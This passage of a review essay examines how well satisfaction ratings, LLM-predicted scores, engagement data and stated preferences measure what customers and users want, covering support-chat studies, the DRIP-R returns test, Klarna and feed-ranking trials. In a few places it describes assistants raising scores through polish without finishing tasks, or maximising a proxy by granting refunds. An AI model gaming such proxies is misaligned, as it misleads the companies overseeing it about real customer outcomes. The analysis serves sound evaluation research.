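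Hong and Potteiger argue that the aspects are useful for finding causes instead. In 4.8% of conversations, the model scored the agent high and the product low, as when a helpful agent dealt with a complaint about pet food that had made an animal sick. The model also labelled each conversation with one main driver of satisfaction. Among the confident answers, 25% gave the main driver as whether the company resolved the issue, 17% as the automated channel and 11% as the agent's handling. These labels may help a company decide which transcripts to read, but the paper does not test them against customers' own stated reasons.

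The most striking result is that conversations with a rating averaged 3.62, while the whole set averaged 2.91. The 3.62 is the model's average score for the 537 rated conversations, although the paper's summary presents it as the survey's result. The average of the customers' own ratings was probably close, since the model's errors on rated chats averaged almost zero. Both groups were scored by the model, which also makes this comparison fairer than the Samsung one. The paper gives 2.91 both for all 8,880 conversations and for the 8,343 without ratings. Both can't be exact, but the difference is only a few hundredths of a point.

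It is harder to know how much of the gap reflects customers' actual satisfaction. In 29 of the 83 chats where the model's prediction differed from the customer's rating by two points or more, the customer gave a higher rating than predicted even though the assistant hadn't solved the problem. One customer who had never received a free sample gave five stars, where the model had predicted two, after getting a case number and a promise of a reply within two working days. If unrated conversations more often end without a solution, this kind of error would lower their average predicted score even if the customers were just as satisfied. Hong and Potteiger accept that the size of the gap is uncertain, because they could check the model only on customers who left ratings.

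### Why dropping the disagreements proves little

Hong and Potteiger also report that the correlation rises from 0.65 to 0.811 if they leave out cases where the model and the customer differed by three points or more, and to 0.914 if they leave out differences of two points or more. They say plainly that this is not a validation, but the figures are in the paper's summary, and a hurried reader could mistake them for the method's accuracy.

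Deleting conversations where a program's score and the customer's rating disagree can create a correlation between the two. Suppose a program gives every conversation a random score from 1 to 5, and customers also choose their ratings at random. The correlation is zero. If all conversations where the two numbers differ by two points or more are deleted, the remaining pairs are equal or one point apart, so high scores go with high ratings and low scores with low ones. Their correlation is about 0.82, although the scores contain no information about the customers.

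A company using the model on unrated conversations couldn't delete the bad predictions, because it would need the missing ratings to find them. A fair test would have the model flag doubtful transcripts first, then compare its scores for the rest with ratings withheld from it. Hong and Potteiger haven't run that test. They also scored each conversation only once, so they can't say how much the scores would change on a second run.

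Reading the chats where the model's predicted rating differed from the customer's was more informative than deleting them. In 23 of the 83 chats, the assistant was fluent and courteous but didn't complete the customer's request. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg bag, but the assistant kept offering guidance on another matter. The model predicted a rating of 4 for that chat, but the customer gave it a 1.

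An assistant trained to raise scores like these could do so just by sounding more polished. The language models that judged empathy in the tests of reward models might also be swayed by polish. Hong and Potteiger propose adding a score for whether the customer's task was completed, but this is also untested.

### How 91% agreement can miss most unhappy customers

*What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026), an earlier Dimension Labs study, used a newer model, GPT-5.4, on 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. Potteiger again used his company's own software. Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations, only 355 of them at 3 or lower. When he reduced both the ratings and the model's predictions to favourable or unfavourable, they agreed 91% of the time, but the model correctly flagged only 31% of the conversations with low ratings.

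An invented set of 1,000 rated conversations with the same rates shows how both can be true:

| | Customer gave a low rating | Customer gave a favourable rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted low | 28 | 27 | 55 |
| Model predicted favourable | 62 | 883 | 945 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The model is right in 28 + 883 = 911 cases, or 91%. But it identifies only 28 of the 90 unhappy customers, or 31%. A program that called every customer happy would be right in 910 cases and identify none of the unhappy customers. The 91% agreement mostly reflects how few customers gave low ratings, as Potteiger himself points out.

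The predictions are still useful for some purposes. Of the 55 conversations the model flags, 28 got a low rating. That is about half, compared with 9% of all rated conversations, so a manager who can read only 50 transcripts a week would do well to start with the flagged ones. But if a retailer used the predictions as its assistant's objective, most unhappy customers would be counted as happy.

Companies have more often used sentiment analysis, which classifies the tone of a customer's language as positive, neutral or negative. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.47 for predicted satisfaction. The two methods found almost the same share of low ratings (30% and 31%). Predicting satisfaction produced fewer false alarms. Only 29% of the conversations that sentiment analysis classified as negative had received a low rating.

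Both methods have trouble with customers who stay polite. One customer asked why she couldn't "just make a refund from the transactions page" and called the process too convoluted. The model predicted a 4, and she gave a 1. Another reported a double charge and called the service a runaround. The model again predicted a 4, and the customer gave a 1. A customer who feels that the shop has accused her of lying may also reply politely and leave, and a model given only the transcript would have little evidence that she was unhappy.

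High ratings also hide problems. In about 62% of conversations, the model classified the customer as satisfied but reporting a specific problem. Those who left a rating gave 4.65 on average, slightly more than satisfied customers who reported no problem. Potteiger calls this "tolerated friction" and recommends passing the problems to the people who build the product. A retailer that looked only at its unhappy customers would miss these problems.

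Customers who rated the fundraising platform were also somewhat more positive than the rest, in both tone and predicted satisfaction. All three data sets therefore suggest that the survey overstates satisfaction, though in each case the evidence about non-raters comes from a model. A company could get more direct evidence by trying hard to reach a random sample of customers who ignored the survey, for instance by telephone.

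### Testing agents on ambiguous returns policies

Ratings and transcripts record what customers happened to ask. To study hard cases deliberately, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, built a test from ambiguities in Amazon's returns policy. For example, the policy accepts items in "unused condition", but it may be unclear whether boots worn once around the house qualify. The researchers, from the Austrian university IT:U and from Amazon, had GPT-4o mini write 500 return requests that depend on such ambiguities. They narrowed these to 40, checked each by hand, and combined each with 10 customer personalities to make 400 scenarios. GPT-4o mini also played the customer, and four other language models took turns as the service agent.

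Every scenario has several defensible outcomes, including refunds, replacements, refusals and transfers to a human. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% each reached a different one. Part of this disagreement is chance. When the researchers repeated a smaller set of scenarios, agreement between two runs of the same model ranged from 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 69.5% for GPT-4.1. Agreement among four models is also a stricter test than agreement between two runs. If every run were a coin toss between two outcomes, two runs would match half the time, while four would match only one time in eight.

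Even the most consistent model gave different outcomes in about three of ten pairs of repeat runs, which is a problem for customers who care about equal treatment. The facts of the case and the policy were the same in both runs, though the simulated customer's wording could vary. Scoring each conversation separately can't detect this inequality, because each outcome is defensible by itself.

DRIP-R uses GPT-5.4 to assign one score for the company's interests and another for the customer's. The company's score rates compliance with the returns policy from 1 to 5. For the customer's score, GPT-5.4 lists her goals from the task description and calculates the share that the agent met. If she wants a refund and free return postage but gets only the refund, her score is 50%.

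Both scores measure less than their names suggest. The compliance score leaves out what a return costs the company and whether the customer comes back, though a company cares about both. Being believed counts towards the customer's score only if the task description lists it as a goal. Otherwise, a refund granted after three suspicious questions scores the same as one granted immediately. A separate part of the test rates the values that the agent's conduct reveals, such as benevolence. This comes closer to measuring tact, but the rating is still a language model's opinion, and no customer with a real return took part.

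People find these judgements difficult too. When pairs of annotators scored 30 conversations, they gave the same score 23% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if both had picked randomly from five points. They were within one point of each other 72% of the time. After they had settled their differences, the language model was within one point of the agreed score 84% of the time. Small differences between agents on these scores therefore mean little.

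Across all four models, agents instructed to be "direct" refused returns more often than those instructed to be "very helpful". A retailer that instructs its assistant to sound warmer may therefore also change who gets a refund. If satisfaction then rises, the retailer can't tell from the rating whether customers liked the tone or the refunds.

The customer's personality mattered much less. Extraverted and neurotic customers did slightly better relative to the company's score, and agreeable ones slightly worse, but no correlation was stronger than about 0.11. Borkakoty and colleagues think this may be unfair, since customers would do worse for being polite. Because the effects are small and the customers were simulated, the result is only a reason to check whether the same pattern appears in real records.

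Giving the agent a definite rule for each ambiguity raised its score for following policy by 0.26 points. Writing down what counts as "unused" may do more for equal treatment than any survey.

### Klarna's change of course

Klarna's assistant did well on the usual measures from the start. According to the company's February 2024 press release, published in FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, it had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a financial improvement of $40 million. Repeat inquiries are a useful addition to satisfaction scores because they don't depend on who answers a survey, but they miss customers who give up and don't write again.

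In May 2025, Siemiatkowski blamed an excessive focus on cost for lower quality and said that customers should always be able to reach a human. Klarna's recruitment drive began with two agents who worked remotely and chose their own hours. The Star reports that Klarna hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it used through outside firms. People had therefore been answering some customers all along. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that the company was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing most employees who left.

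That same month, Klarna told investors that customer satisfaction had remained steady after it introduced the assistant. Its service cost per transaction had fallen from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive, and the company described its quality as "consistently high". PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption* reports that at the end of May Siemiatkowski presented an "always human" initiative that would give employees more time for difficult problems and complaints. By November the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700, according to CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025).

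"Lower quality" and steady satisfaction seem to conflict, and one of the claims may be wrong. Both could also be true if the average hides a decline in difficult cases. Suppose nine in ten contacts are simple, and their average rating rises from 4.4 to 4.5 because the answers come faster. The average for the difficult ones could then fall from 4.0 to 3.1 without changing the overall average of 4.36. Unhappy customers may also have stopped answering the survey. Klarna's public figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

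The early claim that the assistant matched human agents on customer satisfaction has a similar weakness. Ivanova reports that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant in 2024, found that it recited the company's documentation and quickly passed him on to a person. If that was typical, the assistant kept the easy questions and human agents got the hard ones, so equal scores would make the assistant look better than it was. Klarna could check the claim by randomly assigning similar inquiries to human agents or the assistant, and by following up with customers who didn't answer the survey.

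## Field studies of ranking and recommendation systems

Data on behaviour is easier to collect than ratings, because a shop or a social network can record what every user clicks, reads and buys, whereas only a minority answer surveys. Most large social media platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a user will click on, like, comment on or linger over a post. This treats engagement as a revealed preference, which assumes that people want to see the posts they engage with.

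### Why a long session can be a bad sign

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a recommendation platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted a refill.

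Their model gives each user two selves. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay, weighing what it expects to gain against what it could do elsewhere. If each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and impulse alone keeps a session going, the expected session length is 1/(1 − p) items. That is 2 items when p is 0.5 and 10 when p is 0.9, whatever the reflective self gains from them.

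The model can also include the user's reflective self, here with invented numbers. On reflection, the user wants five items on average. Each of those is worth 3, later ones are worth nothing, and every item takes time that would be worth 1 elsewhere. After seeing enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to appeal to impulse. If each item appeals to impulse with probability p, this adds p/(1 − p) items on average.

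| p | Items it wants | Further items | Session length | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 19 | 24 | −9 |

Sessions get longer as the user's gain shrinks. In the last row, a user who can foresee the outcome won't open the app at all. If a platform made its posts steadily more tempting, engagement could therefore climb until the user suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". But longer sessions can also be a good sign. If better posts raised the number of items the reflective self wants from five to ten, with p at 0.5, sessions would last 11 items and the net gain would be 19. Ranking by session length alone would put the 14-item session above this one.

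The platform in this model is designed only to make its users happy, so greed does not cause the problem. The model can't show how much real content resembles chips, and it assumes that only the reflective self's gains count as welfare. Someone who enjoys gossip and sees no harm in it might object to that assumption. To find out how far engagement differs from what people say they want, researchers have to ask people about the posts a platform selects for them.

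### Twitter's ranking in 2023

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one, to separate the effect of the ranking from people's own choices of whom to follow. The study involved 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

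The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents in political posts | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
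| Wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts that Twitter's ranking selected. The ranking did worse than chronological order only for political posts, and an average over all posts would have hidden this.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by stated preference and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping posts by the reader's political opponents, and almost all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Each reader's own wishes may therefore be an incomplete guide to a value such as civility, which concerns how people treat each other.

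Because participants could only answer yes, no or indifferent, many posts tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. The researchers chose that rule themselves rather than deriving it from users' answers. The pool of posts was also small, and Twitter's ranking had selected about half of it for engagement, so it may have contained few civil posts from the other side.

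These results describe a ranking that Twitter used before it became X in July 2023. Another audit from that year, by Bouchaud and colleagues, also found more emotional content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. For *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues collected X feeds in 2025 and had a language model score the posts for 19 human values. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent. Values focused on the individual averaged 4.14 on their measure of strength, compared with 1.55 for values focused on society. They had no chronological feed for comparison, so they can't say how much of this difference the ranking caused.

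### Asking about single posts

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms and on public evidence, including leaked Facebook documents. Platforms have a strong reason to keep ranking by engagement. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months.

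Many platforms now supplement engagement data with item-level surveys, which typically ask a question about a single post, such as "Is this post worth your time?" The platform asks the question about a small random sample of posts, trains a model to predict the answers, and adds the prediction to every post's ranking score. Random sampling gives these surveys an advantage over likes and comments, which come disproportionately from a small group of very active users, but users who answer may still differ from those who don't.

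Five of the seven platforms used such surveys. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. But weak predictions can still be useful for choosing among many posts. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the post with the highest prediction out of 100 will, on average, get an answer half a standard deviation above the mean. With perfect predictions, it would be 2.5 standard deviations above. This assumes that the correlation holds for the highest-scoring posts, where over-optimisation makes errors most likely.

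Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Cunningham and colleagues report that users often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Workshop participants found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube responded with a scale of mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A retailer that asks whether its assistant was polite may also get mostly high ratings, since most replies are polite enough.

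Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term user retention. Other surveys had no such relationship, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on the question, so the claim relies on the companies' own reports. A narrower effect was documented in a 15-day test in 2020, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" survey answers to its ranking of political posts and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

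The evidence on quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it, shows why the length of a trial matters. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months viewing had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after a trial of one or two weeks. A company that judged these changes only by early activity could have rejected YouTube's improvement and adopted Facebook's change, which eventually reduced activity.

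### Broad attitudes and rarely used controls

Ranking changes rarely have a measurable effect on how people feel about their lives, their political opponents or the platform itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the typical effect on these broad attitudes is below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a two-group trial needs about 6,300 people per group. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000 per group. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions". It found no difference in general well-being between users with the change and a group that had not had it for six months.

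These results don't prove that platforms leave people's attitudes unchanged. If a ranking promotes angry posts, people may write more of them, and everyone will then see more anger, including users whose own feeds the experimenters altered. A comparison between users would miss that. A large change for a small group can also look small in an average, since a 10% change for a tenth of users is only a 1% change overall.

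Specific experiences are easier to influence than general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of unfavourable comparison with others fell by 2%, but well-being did not measurably change. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but could hardly raise their general well-being. A retailer would similarly learn more by asking whether a customer felt accused than what she thinks of the company.

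Controls such as "see less like this" let users state a preference whenever they want, but on most platforms at most a few percent of people use any control other than choosing whom to follow. According to an internal document from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Because the default has such a large effect, neither figure is a good estimate of how many people want the counts hidden.

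Even rare signals can improve a ranking if a model generalises from them. Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Using the model's predictions in ranking raised the "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

### Feeds ranked by the user's values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked users directly about their values instead of about posts. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, whose 19 values include caring, tradition, achievement and independent thought. In their first experiment, 141 X users filled in a 57-item questionnaire on how important each value was to them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored posts from the users' own feeds from 0 to 6 on each value. In an earlier check, the model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95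 points, slightly less than the 1.07 points by which one person typically differed from the others.

The program ranks a feed by a weighted sum of each post's value scores. The user's weights run from −1, for a value she wants to see less of, to 1, for one she wants to see more of.

The scale has a drawback for values that people mostly notice when someone violates them. A score of 0 can mean that a value is absent from a post or that the post contradicts it. A cruel joke and a weather report can both score 0 on caring, so a feed ranked by caring would promote kind posts but would not place cruel ones below neutral ones. A scale like this would be a poor choice for a returns desk, where avoiding an insult may matter more than extra warmth.

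Each participant saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, X's own and one ranked by a value important to that person, and had to say which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time. If participants guessed correctly half the time when they couldn't tell, they recognised the feed in about 52% of trials.

In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one slider, and 61.5% if they had changed more than one. After the same correction for guessing, these figures fall to 45% and 23%. A score that combines several values may be accurate and still produce a result in which users can't recognise their own choices.

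Recognition also varied by value in the first experiment. It was 89.7% for caring but 47.1%, no better than chance, for interpersonal conformity, Schwartz's term for avoiding upsetting or harming other people. Of the 19 values, this is the closest to tact. The 47.1% figure comes from only 17 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 71%. But low recognition would make sense if tact often means leaving things unsaid, which is hard to spot in a list of posts.

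The experiments did not test whether people preferred the new feeds. When users could move all the sliders, the order of posts was almost unrelated to X's own (a rank correlation of 0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues read too much into this when they take it as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. Sorting posts by almost any property unrelated to engagement would also give a correlation near zero. Users' slider settings correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers, at 0.39 on average. Someone can care about tradition at home without wanting to read about it online, so a general questionnaire is a rough guide to what they want from a particular service.

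### What people choose for someone else

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant had one minute to react instinctively to a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but engaged with both about equally in the mock feed.

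The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have it. The instructions may also have widened it, since they asked for instinct in one task and an ideal in the other. Still, some participants recognised the problem from their own experience. One had liked a conspiracy-theory post and then received many similar, unwanted posts.

In interviews, participants designed a news feed for an invented person, such as a 24-year-old liberal activist. They favoured trustworthy sources and kept about as much political variety as a feed ranked by engagement. Ranking by the Twitter users' stated preferences, by contrast, had mostly removed the other side's posts. Kim and colleagues deliberately balanced the political views in their materials, and 30% of their sample were independents, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differed, as the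 Twitter users said what they themselves wanted to see, while Kim and colleagues' participants chose for someone else and explained their choices to an interviewer.

A retailer could get a similar split in answers. A customer asked what she wants for her own boots will probably ask for an immediate refund, but she may accept a photo check if asked what rule the shop should apply to everyone. Both answers are stated preferences, but only the second question prompts her to think about equal treatment.

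### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, ran two field experiments with the French public employment service to test how best to combine stated preferences with another objective. One score measured how well a vacancy matched the job seeker's stated criteria and profile. The service set the weights for this score, giving about a third each to occupation and skills and less than 7% to pay. The other score came from a model trained on past hires and mainly reflected the chance of getting the job. The two scores differed widely, and on average the vacancy with the best hiring score ranked 2,027th on stated criteria.

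In March 2022, the researchers invited 102,314 job seekers by email, and 18,947 took part. Each saw ten vacancies chosen by one of five randomly assigned rankings. The most successful ranking took the half of the candidate vacancies with the best hiring scores and ordered them by stated criteria. People clicked on 4.8% of its vacancies, compared with 4.2% when the ranking used stated criteria alone, and gave it the highest average ratings. Applications rose by about 16% from a base of 0.45%, but the evidence for this increase is weak.

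Stated criteria alone came last even in job seekers' own ratings of the vacancies. Job seekers may reasonably have given low ratings to attractive jobs they had little chance of getting. The median chance of success was 2% for vacancies chosen by stated criteria and 6% for those chosen by hiring score. Alternatively, the service's weights may misrepresent what job seekers care about. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but in either case a company shouldn't assume that a score built from customers' stated wishes will please them.

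In the second experiment, in June 2023, the researchers invited 150,000 people, of whom 30,973 took part, and compared six rankings. One ranked vacancies by how likely the person was to apply, and another by how likely the person was to be hired, using stated criteria and predicted applications as inputs. Both led to about twice as many applications as ranking by stated criteria alone. Hires were too rare to compare reliably, at about four per 10,000 recommendations in the group whose vacancies were ranked by stated criteria alone. Neither experiment had a group without recommendations, so they can't show whether the lists helped anyone find work.

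Bied and colleagues also explain why a system shouldn't simply maximise applications. An application shows that a job seemed worth the effort of applying, but not how much the person would gain from it. Under their assumptions, the value of showing someone a vacancy is proportional to

h × (−ln(1 − a))

where a is the chance that she applies and h is the chance that she gets the job if she does. Take a vacancy with a 2% chance of an application and a 2% chance of success. Its value is 0.0004. A vacancy with a 1% chance of an application and a 6% chance of success has a value of 0.0006. A system that maximised applications would show her the first, although the second is worth 50% more to her.

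The ranking that predicted applications performed well by this standard, and the one that combined all three kinds of information performed slightly better. However, the standard comes from the researchers' own model, which they estimated from the same experiments, so these results are not independent evidence that job seekers ended up better off.

Combining stated wishes with behaviour is also hard in practice. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes the building of POPROX, a research platform that has sent subscribers personalised newsletters of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale and can change their answers at any time. The team found no public data set of such stated interests, so it trained its model on clicks and added a separate ranking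 by topic.

The newsletter team found no straightforward way to decide how much to weight each ranking. Few standard accuracy measures show whether recommendations respect what people asked for, so the team relies largely on reading the newsletters, a method it calls "taste-testing" and does not find entirely satisfactory. It could instead randomly assign subscribers different blends of the rankings, as Bied and colleagues did with job seekers, but it would still have to choose which outcome to judge them by.

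### Why a successful trial may not validate the signal

A randomised trial can show that adding a signal to a ranking improves some outcome, but not that the signal measures what its name suggests, because the improvement could come from anything that varies with the signal. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms experimented with survey wording until they found questions whose answers correlated with existing quality measures. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether a post is "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Ranking posts by those answers could reduce misinformation in a trial whatever people had in mind when they answered.

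Suppose the retailer asks some customers whether the shop believed them, trains a model to predict their answers, and adds the prediction to its assistant's score. It tries the new score on a random half of its customers, and they complain less often than the other half. The new score may have made the assistant more trusting, but it may also have led the assistant to grant more refunds, because customers who get refunds tend to say that the shop believed them.

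To tell these apart, the retailer would need to vary the refund and the questioning separately. In this invented example, the table shows how many customers say that the shop took their word:

| | Assistant accepts her account | Assistant questions her account |
|---|---|---|
| Refund granted | 90% | 85% |
| Refund refused | 30% | 25% |

A refund raises the figure by 60 points, while accepting the customer's account raises it by only 5. A system that maximised this signal would reduce complaints, but it would gain far more by granting refunds than by questioning honest customers less.
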